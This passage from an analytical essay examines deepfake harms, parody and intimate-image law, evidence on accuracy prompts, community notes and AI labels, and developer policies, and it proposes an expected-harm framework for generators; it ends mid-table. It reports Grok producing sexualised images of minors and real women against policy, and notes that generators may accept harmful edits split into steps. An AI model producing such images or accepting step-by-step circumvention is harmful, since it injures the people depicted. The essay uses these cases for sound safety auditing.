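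Rini and Cohen call it *illocutionary harm* when a fake forces someone to discuss something she would rather not. The imagined politician who has to deny having sex with a pig suffers this harm. They think a fake can cause it even if its content is true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. De Rossi was not ready to come out and did not want to lie, so she avoided the subject, and respectable newspapers left her alone. A deepfake of her announcing that she was a lesbian would have forced her to confirm or deny it.

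However, the example works only because the newspapers would have taken the announcement for real news. If the deepfake had been clearly labeled, de Rossi could probably have ignored it as she ignored the photographs. The politician's case is different because the mockery forces him to respond. So a fake that nobody believes can force a person to speak, but this seems to require either some doubt about whether it is real or a great deal of ridicule.

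The third injury, *panoptic gaslighting*, depends entirely on belief. A campaign of slightly altered videos of a person's own life leads her to doubt her memory. Rini and Cohen cite an experiment that showed people faked footage of themselves cheating in a gambling game. Some signed a confession, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. The video harmed these people because it convinced them, and a reliable label would have protected them.

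### Authority over one's own image

Kirkpatrick argues that a sexual deepfake wrongs a woman even when nobody believes it, because it usurps her authority over her own image. He defends this by starting with other wrongs that do no harm. A man who walks through your house while you are out and disturbs nothing has still wronged you, and so has someone who secretly breaks a promise to you. Following the philosopher David Owens, Kirkpatrick says these acts are wrong because people have an interest in controlling what others may do to them and their property, apart from any interest in avoiding damage.

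He then argues that we have a similar interest in our faces and voices. People act in public through their appearance, so they have an interest in being the only source of what they seem to do. A deepfake makes someone appear to do something she didn't choose to do. It therefore wrongs her unless she agreed to it, even if its maker never shares it.

Kirkpatrick argues that a watermark or disclaimer does not make a deepfake acceptable, because it may prevent viewers from being deceived but does not give the maker permission. He compares this to forging a cheque. Suppose you owe a man £50 and intend to pay, but he first steals your chequebook, forges your signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. He has received only what you owed him, but he has wronged you, because it was for you to authorise the payment. Admitting the forgery would not make it acceptable.

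Kirkpatrick applies this even to a deepfake that shows something true. Someone might use a body double to copy a scene from a pornographic film frame by frame, then add the original actor's face. The actor did perform the scene, and anyone can watch it, so the copy reveals nothing new and gives no false idea of what he has done. Kirkpatrick thinks the copy still wrongs him, because he agreed to the original performance but not to the one someone else manufactured.

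One objection is that this argument would also rule out ordinary uses of people's images. People show a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger, paint celebrities from photographs and draw cruel cartoons of politicians, all without permission, and few of us think they need it.

Kirkpatrick replies that a painter or cartoonist *depicts* a person, whereas a deepfake *simulates* her. A painting is the artist's interpretation, made with the artist's own skill. A deepfake's maker feeds data about her face or voice into an algorithm, which produces a new performance that seems to be hers. He says we have no right to stop people from interpreting us, but we can object when they use our features as raw material.

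This reply puts too much weight on how an image is made. Suppose a skilled painter and an image generator produce identical, photorealistic nudes of the same woman. She would probably object to both for the same reason. The rule also threatens satire. If a picture is wrong because someone fed a politician's photographs into an algorithm, he could object to an AI-generated cartoon but not to the same cartoon drawn by hand. Kirkpatrick could answer that a cartoon does not appear to be the politician's own performance. But then the wrong would depend on how the picture looks as well as how it was made, and a maker could avoid it by making a fake look artificial.

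Kirkpatrick also says that sharing a real intimate photograph without permission violates the same authority, although it involves no algorithm. This suggests the narrower principle that people have special authority over how others see them sexually, which would avoid most of the difficulty. It would rule out both the painted nude and the generated one, and allow both versions of the cartoon. It would not rule out a harmless, clearly labelled deepfake of someone reading the weather forecast, but it is less obvious that such a deepfake is wrong.

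### What the law requires viewers to believe

Defamation law protects reputations from false statements, so it usually matters whether an audience could take a statement as fact. The leading American case on parody is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, had printed a mock advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described having drunken sex with his mother. Small print at the bottom said it was a parody and readers should not take it seriously.

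The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the advertisement as describing real events. It awarded him damages for emotional distress, but the Supreme Court overturned the award. The Court did not doubt that the advertisement was cruel, but it held that a public figure cannot recover damages for distress caused by such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or recklessly ignored might be false. Under this rule, a politician shown in a humiliating video that is openly artificial will usually have no claim for defamation or emotional distress, however much it hurts him.

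Other areas of law do not require anyone to be deceived. Kirkpatrick cites the American *right of publicity*, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. In 1977 the Supreme Court sided with a performer after a broadcaster showed his "human cannonball" act on television without his permission. The footage was real, so no viewers were deceived. However, this right mainly protects the commercial value of a person's identity, so it is of little help to someone whose classmates make a sexual deepfake of her for fun.

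Laws on intimate images fill some of this gap. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain sexual deepfakes online without the consent of the person shown. If that person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it, and psychological harm is enough. They do not have to show that any viewer thought the picture was real. But the offence requires publication, so a man who makes such a picture of a woman and keeps it to himself does not commit it, although Kirkpatrick would say he has wronged her.

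The Act is less clear about pictures that the publisher openly labels as fake, because its definition of a "digital forgery" does not mention labels. The definition covers an intimate image that is "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" when "viewed as a whole by a reasonable person". This tests how realistic the picture is, so it excludes cartoons and crude fakes, however degrading they are.

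A man who posts a realistic nude of his former girlfriend under the caption "this is AI" still appears to be covered by the law, because the picture itself looks like a photograph. He would have a better argument if he had stamped the words across the image, since a reasonable person who viewed it "as a whole" could then tell that it was not authentic. A prosecutor could reply that the words reveal where the picture came from without making the body look any less real, and that Congress is unlikely to have meant a three-word watermark to be a complete defence. The prosecutor's reading seems better because the law counts psychological harm, but the text does not settle the question.

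## What accuracy prompts, fact-checks and labels can and cannot do

Accuracy prompts, fact-checks and labels help people notice, or care, that an item is false. They should therefore work best against deception, and the evidence mostly supports this. They may also reduce harm from fakes that deceive nobody, because some people who would knowingly share a falsehood don't want to be seen doing it.

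### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt reminds people to think about whether what they share is true, without mentioning any particular item. Researchers usually ask people to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline, but some show a 30-second video or ask how important it is to share only accurate news. A prompt is meant to draw people's attention to accuracy, not to make them care about it more.

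Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group ran in the United States between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. People who saw no prompt rated their willingness to share false headlines at 0.341 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompts lowered this by 0.034, or 10 per cent. They had no significant effect on willingness to share true headlines, which averaged about 0.40 either way. Pennycook and Rand included their unpublished experiments, so they did not select the successful ones.

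They also report that prompts increased "sharing discernment", which is willingness to share true headlines minus willingness to share false ones, by 72 per cent. This sounds much more impressive but describes the same result. Discernment was only 0.053 without a prompt, so an increase of 0.038 is a large percentage.

Accuracy prompts reduce the sharing of false headlines much less than making people judge every headline does. In the experiment that divided sharing into inattention, confusion and preference, participants who rated each headline first shared about half as many false ones. The two studies measured sharing differently, but a prompt seems to achieve roughly a fifth of the reduction that full attention would. This may be because many people don't take the prompt in. Prompts had no significant effect on the roughly one third of participants who failed most of the attention checks.

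Accuracy prompts have limited value against fakes because they mainly reduce the sharing of headlines that look implausible. Someone who stops to think about a realistic deepfake may still believe it is real, and someone who posts a cartoonish AI image already knows it is artificial. Prompts help when the sharer could recognise a fake but hasn't. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022), Pennycook and Rand accept that a prompt should make no meaningful difference to people who knowingly share falsehoods. They also do not know whether prompts affect the few accounts that share the most misinformation.

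In 2022 the psychologist Steve Rathje and his colleagues argued that accuracy prompts had little or no effect on American conservatives, who share more false news. They then tested this together with researchers who disagreed. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and analysed them in 70 different ways. Prompts improved the quality of what Republicans or conservatives shared in all 70 analyses, but in half of them the improvement was significantly smaller than among Democrats or liberals. Even if prompts work less well on conservatives, that would not prove that conservatives share falsehoods knowingly, since people who sincerely believe a headline will also go on sharing it after thinking about it.

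Effects on real platforms are smaller still. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports an experiment on 33 million Facebook users, in which researchers at Meta replaced a few of the advertisements users saw with accuracy prompts. Users who had shared misinformation in the previous week were 2.6 per cent less likely to share any in the hour after their first prompt. The published figures imply that the proportion of these users who shared misinformation in that hour fell from about 2.19 to 2.13 per cent, or six fewer people in every 10,000. Over the full three weeks, in which users saw about three prompts each, the researchers detected no effect.

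More frequent prompts may do better. A separate team showed Twitter users about three a day for at least eight days, in experiments with 75,763 people. Among active users who had recently shared misinformation, the probability of sharing low-quality content fell by between 3.7 and 6.3 per cent. Effects of this size are typical of online advertisements, which people easily ignore. A prompt that appeared when someone pressed the share button might do more. But Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) reported null results in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, after running advertising campaigns that aimed a video about emotional manipulation at 967,640 users of X.

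### Community notes and the problem of time

Unlike a prompt, a fact-check identifies what is wrong with a particular item. On X, users write community notes and rate each other's. A note appears beneath a post only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. This requirement protects the system from partisan voting, but it delays notes.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied 6,757 posts that received notes between March and June 2023. They compared each post with a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way before the note was attached, but on which no proposed note had appeared. After a note was attached, a post gained 46.1 per cent fewer reposts, 44.1 per cent fewer likes and 13.5 per cent fewer views than it otherwise would have. Over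 the post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.6 per cent.

The gap between the two figures shows how late the notes were. If a note prevents a proportion c of later reposts, and a proportion s of all reposts would have happened before it appeared, the total reduction is

c(1 − s)

With c = 0.461 and a total of 0.116, s is about 0.75. So three-quarters of the sharing was over before readers saw the correction. Speed made a large difference:

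| Time between post and note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Old posts whose notes took more than 47 hours to appear gained more views and replies than expected, possibly because the notes drew attention to them. Notes about altered media were among those associated with the largest reductions, but Slaughter and colleagues caution that the type of note may not be the cause. Estimates also vary between studies. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one team that first found a 61 per cent reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement.

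X has since tried to speed up the process by automatically attaching existing notes to other posts with the same image and by letting AI systems propose notes. One AI writer was the first to propose a lasting note on 60 per cent of posts, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. But faster writing does not shorten the wait for ratings, and most notes never get enough of them. *Better with Experience* (2026) found that raters had judged only 10.1 per cent of health notes helpful.

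Most false posts therefore still have no note. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, NewsGuard found that X had failed to flag 93.1 per cent of false claims about the vote (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Meta has replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system. On Instagram, notes covered 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked (Mantzarlis, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026). Mantzarlis's later article, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026), describes the system's first national election.

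### "Made by AI" and "misleading"

A label that describes how someone made an item is different from one that warns it may mislead. An AI label on a harmless picture of a cat is accurate but doesn't warn of anything. The edited clip of Amit Shah badly misled people but would not qualify for an AI label, because its maker only cut a real recording.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the post with or without a label. Participants then reported how likely they were to share the post and, after an unrelated task, how much they believed its main claim.

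All the labels made people more sceptical. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.27 for a label that called the image manipulated and 0.23 for one that called it false. The AI label had almost no effect on willingness to share (a non-significant fall of 0.04), while the other labels reduced it. In the second experiment, the AI label again had no significant effect on sharing. A label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

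So a platform that wants people to stop sharing a fake should probably warn them that it is misleading, as well as saying where it came from, but the evidence for this is not very strong. In the second experiment, all the effects on sharing were small, and many were not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The first experiment does not prove that the AI label affected belief and sharing differently. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect on sharing ran from −0.15 to 0.08, so the label may have reduced sharing as much as it reduced belief.

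Before an item can be labelled as misleading, someone has to decide what is true, which is slower and more controversial than detecting whether AI made it. Either kind of label can also affect how people judge items without one. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that people may treat a missing label as a sign that an image is authentic, and that wrongly labelling a real photograph could make people distrust it.

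Another experiment, on text, is often cited as evidence that AI labels do not work. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that about 92 per cent of those who saw a label believed it. Even so, the labels made no significant difference to persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share.

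Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced persuasion by at most about 1.7 of the 9.74 points. But this is weak evidence about fake images. The quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors, so participants had no strong reason to change their minds on learning that the author was an AI. A photograph of an arrest, however, is evidence only if somebody took it at the arrest. Results for other kinds of text are also mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI.

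A camera or editing program can attach a signed provenance record to a file, showing when and how someone made it and what they changed. This could help the owner of a genuine recording answer a politician who calls it a deepfake. It is less useful for catching fakes, because anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and most real images have no record either. The record also covers only the file's origin and edits, so a genuine video of body bags in Goma would keep a valid record even if someone presented it as a burial in South Africa.

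### Reputation and social cover

A defence such as a fact-check can reduce sharing without changing what people believe about the item, because it can take away their excuse for sharing it. A man who cites a faked video to justify deportations may already doubt that it is real, but once a public note identifies it as fake, his colleagues can no longer assume that he was honestly mistaken.

The best evidence for this comes from the experiments on social cover, in which people were less willing to post an opinion they already held when they had no excuse for doing so. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with a label on a fake. An obvious first step would be to ask participants what they think of the person who posted the image, which Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge they did not do.

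The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study of whether public notes lead people to delete their posts on X. It covered 264,600 posts from 2024 and early 2025. A note appears publicly if its helpfulness score is at least 0.4, so posts with notes just above and just below that score should be otherwise similar. People were 32 per cent more likely to delete a post if its note was public than if only the programme's contributors could see it. Verified users were particularly quick to delete. Huaxia Rui, one of the researchers, attributes this to people's worries about their online reputation.

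He may well be right, but the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of reputation from that of belief. An author may never see a note that is visible only to contributors, so she could first learn of her mistake from a public note. To isolate the effect of embarrassment, researchers would have to send every author the correction privately and then show it to the followers of only some of them.

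It is also unclear whether notes change what readers believe. In the study by Slaughter and colleagues, likes and reposts fell more than three times as much as views did. The researchers suggest that users may have become less willing to show support publicly without agreeing any less. But earlier tests by the company found that notes reduced likes and reposts by 25 to 34 per cent, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a company survey in which notes made people about 26 per cent less likely to agree with a post. These figures are close enough that changed beliefs could account for most of the fall in likes and reposts.

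Slaughter and colleagues also found that notes shortened the chains along which a post passed from person to person. This suggests that notes had less effect on people who got the post directly from its author. These people may feel more loyal to the author or be more likely to share her beliefs.

Concern for reputation also does little to restrain people whose audience does not care about accuracy. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts or, where a proposed note never appeared, before and after an equivalent moment. On average, a first note did not change how much people posted (estimated change −0.1 per cent, confidence interval −2.7 to 2.6). It also had no significant effect on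 how many misleading posts they wrote, as judged by a language model. The quarter of accounts that had been the most misleading beforehand posted 10.2 per cent more after a note, and there was weaker evidence that they posted more misleading material.

Defiance could explain this increase. It would also fit the theory that people share falsehoods to prove their loyalty, since a public correction makes the falsehood more obvious to outsiders. Both explanations are speculative because Chuai and colleagues did not measure motives. Their results do suggest that a note can limit the damage from one post without discouraging its author from writing another.

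The reputational damage may also be slow to appear. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Approach Tackling Misinformation Affect Audience Engagement?*, found that engagement with authors whose posts were corrected rose in the short term and fell in the long term. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that followers stayed loyal after community fact-checks.

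An AI label may even supply an excuse. Someone who shares a labelled picture can't claim that she thought it was real, but she can more easily claim that she was joking, as White House officials did about the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong. A warning that the picture misrepresents a real arrest would leave less room for that excuse. This is another reason to prefer such a warning when a picture concerns a real event, though researchers have not tested whether the two labels differ in this way.

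If every doubtful source carries a warning, people with unpopular opinions will have fewer excuses that let them speak safely, and some of those opinions deserve a hearing. For example, the Democrat who opposes defunding the police uses the study on violent crime as cover, but her opinion is sincere and may be correct.

### Corrections that work and change little

A correction can also change belief without preventing harm, as the fact-check of the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes did. Similarly, it can fail to stop people from sharing a fake if their reason for sharing it doesn't depend on its being real. Amy Kremer had such a reason for keeping the puppy picture up, so a community note could not have changed her mind. That would have required convincing her either that hurricane victims were not suffering, which was false, or that a fake was a poor way to help them.

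Better accuracy-based defences could still do a lot of good against false news. People who share a false headline usually do not seem to know it is false, and much of this sharing might stop if everyone saw a correction in time, accepted it and cared about it. Notes and prompts fall far short of this mainly because they are late, missing or easy to overlook. Accuracy-based defences have less potential against openly artificial images, which more people presumably share knowing they are fake, and almost none against sexual deepfakes, whose viewers already know they are fake.

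### Measures that do not depend on accuracy

Some measures reduce harm whether or not people believe a fake. One is friction, which makes sharing slower or more laborious. WhatsApp, for example, lets users forward a message to no more than five chats at a time. To see why such a limit could matter, suppose each person who receives a video has a 10% chance of forwarding it. If each person who forwards it sends it to 20 new people, the number of new recipients doubles at every step. If each sends it to only five, the number halves at every step, and the video soon stops spreading. On average, it reaches a total of two people for each original recipient, including that recipient.

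The calculation is the same whether people believe the video or enjoy it as a joke. The limit would slow a true flood warning just as much, which is its main drawback for speech. In practice it would have less effect than these invented numbers imply, because a determined person can forward a message several times.

A platform can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. This could be efficient, because relatively few accounts are responsible for most misinformation. In the data that Chuai and colleagues collected, 36 per cent of corrected accounts had more than one noted post, and these accounts received 76 per cent of the corrections. But limiting reach may conflict with a platform's business. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites an economic model in which a platform that maximises engagement will amplify misinformation, though it adds that such models can't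 show which part of a real recommendation system to change. Hidden limits also seriously harm free speech, because people can't appeal against a decision they don't know about.

Appeals to social norms might work on people who share fakes knowingly, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Pennycook and Rand report that merely telling people others value accuracy was not particularly effective. In a 2026 randomised trial, *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation*, prompts made people more willing to flag false posts about cancer and less willing to like them, but prompts with a social cue did no better than ordinary ones. These norms were about accuracy, though, and someone who knows a humiliating picture is fake might respond better to a friend who calls it cruel. Researchers could test that fairly easily.

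Removing a fake can stop all five kinds of harm from growing if the platform acts before people copy it. The effect on the person who posted the fake depends on how the platform enforces its rules. Chuai and colleagues cite studies in which deleting posts that broke the rules, or explaining why they were deleted, led to fewer violations later. In another study, temporary bans led users to post more material of lower quality.

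Removal is also the measure most likely to suppress legitimate speech. A rule against every false image would cover the parody of Jerry Falwell and the picture of a landlord bathing in banknotes. Rui says that trying to define misinformation objectively and then remove it "is controversial and may even backfire". A narrower rule against sexual images made without consent avoids most of this problem, because a moderator does not have to decide whether an image is true or whether anyone believed it.

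Finally, authorities can protect the people a fake is likely to hurt. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. During the bomb threats in Springfield, guarding schools was useful whether the callers were angry neighbours or foreign hoaxers. Such protection usually restricts speech less than general removal does, but people can use takedown requests to remove lawful pictures that embarrass them, and a heavy police presence can inflame a crowd, as it seems to have done in Baltimore.

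The table compares how well these defences work against each route to harm. Entries in italics are inferred from how the defence works, and researchers have not tested them directly on fakes.

| Defence | Deception | Expression and coordination | Pretext | Influence on viewers who know | Injury to the person shown | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | Slight | *Very little* | *Very little* | *None* | *Very little* | Brief effect, easy to ignore |
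| Community note or fact-check | Good if early | *Some, through reputation* | *Some, by removing the excuse* | Little | *Little* | Often late or missing |
| "Made by AI" label | Some | Little | *Mixed: allows "I was joking"* | Little | *Almost none* | Misses cheap fakes |
| "Misleading" label | Some | *Some* | *Some, by removing the excuse* | *Little* | *Almost none* | Someone must judge the truth |
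| Provenance record | *Some* | *None* | *Helps to rebut false denials* | *None* | *None* | Easy to remove |
| Friction and limits on reach | *Good* | *Good* | *Some* | *Good* | *Some* | Can slow or hide legitimate posts |
| Social norms | Slight | *Some* | *Some* | *None* | *Some* | Can silence honest opinions |
| Removal | *Good if early* | *Good if early* | *Some* | *Good if early* | *Good if early* | Can suppress satire and true material |
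| Protection of targets | *None* | *None* | *Limits the damage* | *None* | *Some* | Cost, and misuse of takedown requests |

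## How an AI system should judge a request to make synthetic media

Fact-checks and labels deal with fakes that already exist. A company that runs an image or video generator can act earlier, by training its system to refuse a request or suggest a less harmful version. The system then needs a way to tell which requests are likely to do harm. The simplest is the deception test, which depends only on whether a viewer would take the result for real. Developers and lawmakers already use this test for some kinds of fake, and judge others by consent or hostility.

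### What developers prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using a person's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rule allows an obviously artificial picture of someone who did not consent to it, because viewers would not think it was real. OpenAI separately prohibits harassment and non-consensual intimate content, whether or not it deceives anyone.

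Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older. xAI, the developer of Grok, now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). All four companies combine rules about deception with rules that apply even if everyone knows the item is fake:

| Company | Prohibited if it deceives | Prohibited even if it deceives nobody |
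|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Impersonation; a likeness used without consent that could pass for real | Harassment; non-consensual intimate content; hate-based violence; political campaigning |
| Anthropic | Misleading information about people, groups or events; impersonation; undisclosed synthetic media of candidates | Incitement to violence or hateful behaviour; humiliation and harassment; non-consensual intimate imagery |
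| Google | Impersonation and misleading claims about government, if the aim is to deceive | Hate speech; harassment and insults; incitement to violence; non-consensual intimate imagery |
| SpaceXSI | Deceptive impersonation; fabricated evidence | Nudified or pornographic likenesses of real people; promoting critical harm to human life |

The companies differ most over a labelled fake that stirs up hostility to a group. Google's ban on hate speech and Anthropic's ban on promoting hateful behaviour would both cover it. OpenAI's nearest rule concerns violence, and SpaceXSI has no general rule against hatred, though it prohibits "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities".

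Rules that do not depend on deception can also be too broad. Google prohibits "the insulting of others", and Anthropic prohibits using its products to humiliate individuals. Read literally, these rules would prohibit most political cartoons. Google says it may make exceptions for artistic reasons or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its rule on impersonation, but does not repeat the exemption in its rule on humiliation. Whoever applies these policies therefore has to decide which insults matter, with little guidance on how.

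Consent is hard to check too. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that by March 2026, people who uploaded a picture of someone to OpenAI's video app Sora had to state that the person had agreed. Someone making a deepfake of an enemy can lie about this. The dead cannot consent. After complaints from the family of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI said that there are "strong free speech interests" in depicting dead historical figures, but that their estates could opt out, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

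### Labelling laws in the EU and India

The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Since 2 August 2026, anyone who makes one for professional purposes has had to disclose that it is artificial, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

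This is a fairly strict deception test. The European Commission (2026) explained in guidelines that the maker need not intend to deceive anyone, and that it may be enough for the item to fool one part of its foreseeable audience, such as children or elderly people. If the White House had been bound by this rule, it could not have defended its altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong by saying that people who live online would recognise a meme. The subject need not exist either, as long as it plausibly could, so the girl with the puppy would count but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. In response to a draft of the guidelines, the think tank interface objected that this standard requires labels on anything that could hypothetically be real.

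Realistic satire also needs a label. The label can be discreet, so that it does not spoil the joke, but only if viewers can tell that the work is satire. The Commission's example is an altered image of a politician in a scene that makes fun of his policies.

The Commission says the duty to label deepfakes does not cover someone who makes them in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. A student who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate would not have to label it, nor would an angry resident who fakes a video of a crime. The company whose generator they used must still put a machine-readable mark in the file, but viewers will not see it.

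A label also does not make a deepfake lawful. The Commission says that a platform assessing a complaint about an illegal image should ignore any label on it. For sexual images, EU lawmakers no longer rely on deception at all. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). Under the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the person's face, voice or body must seem credible, but the setting need not. The ban would therefore cover a realistic nude of a real woman standing on the moon. It applies to a general-purpose generator only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its developer has not taken adequate steps to prevent them.

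India's government announced rules on 10 February 2026. They cover audio and images that appear real and people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event", as the law firm Freshfields reports. Platforms must label this material and remove unlawful items within three hours of a valid notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The largest platforms must also ask users whether their posts are synthetic and check the answers, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY notifies Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Amendment*.

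The Indian definition includes anything "altered using a computer resource", which seems broad enough to cover the clip of Amit Shah with eight seconds missing. According to ThePrint, the ministry exempts routine editing only if it does not distort the meaning. The EU's labelling duty would cover the same clip only if someone had used AI to cut it.

### What generators make in practice

A company's rules show what it wants its generator to refuse, but the generator may behave differently. In the first days of 2026, Grok published images of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent breach of xAI's policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). By mid-January, xAI said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures to show real people in bikinis and similar clothing, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From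 Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Months later, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

These reports show that the safeguards failed, but not how often. NewsGuard did measure a rate for Sora, which refused four of 20 requests to illustrate false claims. But with so few requests, the true refusal rate for similar ones could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 per cent. The test also covered only false claims, so it doesn't measure how Sora handles requests that are harmful without being deceptive.

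A better audit would include requests that a generator should accept, since one that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests. It would also test whole conversations. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* points out that a system may refuse to alter an image all at once but agree to make the same changes one at a time.

### Six questions about a request

The five routes to harm suggest what a system should consider besides realism. Suppose someone asks for a video, styled as phone footage, of men from a named minority beating a shopkeeper.

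1. *Who appears in it, and did they agree?* Consent matters most for sexual images and for words put into a real person's mouth. The men in this video are invented, so nobody can consent for them, but real members of the minority will have to live with the result.
2. *What claim or permission does it carry?* A video can suggest that something happened, that a group is dangerous, or that it is acceptable to hurt them. A label denies only the first of these.
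3. *Who already wants to act on it, and against whom?* An item is more dangerous if an organised group already wants to attack the people it shows. The neo-Nazis in Springfield had been harassing Haitians before anyone mentioned pets.
4. *Is there a live trigger?* The video would be much more dangerous on the day that someone really attacked a shopkeeper than a year later. An election, a riot or a disaster can have the same effect.
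5. *What does generation add to a cheap fake?* If the user could do the same damage with old footage and a false caption, refusing achieves little.
6. *Would a label remove the harm?* It might if the harm depends on viewers thinking the footage is real, and if the label stays attached.

The answer to the fifth question will probably change as generators improve. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, some can now keep the same face or object consistent across many pictures, so that several fakes of one event seem to confirm each other. Others search the web for details and can put a real street sign into a picture of an incident that never happened. Someone with only old footage would struggle to do either. But a rumour like the one about pets in Springfield can spread without a picture.

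### Expected harm

The answers can be combined into an estimate of expected harm:

H = p₁s₁a₁ + p₂s₂a₂ + p₃s₃a₃ + p₄s₄a₄ + p₅s₅a₅

There is one term for each route: deception, expression and coordination, pretext, influence on viewers who know, and injury to the person shown. For each route,

- p is the probability that the harm happens if the system makes the item;
- s is how severe the harm would be;
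- a is the added contribution, meaning the fraction of the risk that would disappear if the system refused.

If q is the probability that the same harm happens after a refusal, then a = (p − q) / p. If the chance of a riot is 4 per cent with the video and 3 per cent without it, the video adds one percentage point to the risk, and a is a quarter. This is the counterfactual test used earlier for riots and invasions, applied before the event, when the probabilities are much harder to know.

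If some rioters believe a video and others use it as an excuse, the system should divide the probability of a riot between the two routes so that it doesn't count the same riot twice. Under the deception test, only the probability assigned to belief matters.

The system should make the item if its benefit, B, is greater than H. It should also repeat the calculation for safer versions, such as a labelled version, a cartoon or one with a fictional setting, and choose the version with the largest B − H. A generator could not do this precisely for every request, and nobody has measured most of these numbers. The formula is more useful for writing rules and test cases, because people who disagree about a request have to say which number they disagree about.

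### Four requests

In these examples, one point of severity is a bad day for one person, 100 points is serious and lasting harm to one person, and 1,000 points is a riot that does serious harm to ten people. All the numbers are invented.

One user wants a cartoon of the prime minister as a baby throwing banknotes out of a pram. Another wants a video of members of a minority beating a shopkeeper, clearly labelled as AI-generated, on the day of a real attack by an unknown person. A university student wants a sexual image of an adult classmate with "FAKE" written across it. A film-maker wants realistic footage of election workers burning ballots in an invented county, for a thriller.

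| Route (p × s × a) | Cartoon | Labelled crime video | Sexual image | Film footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
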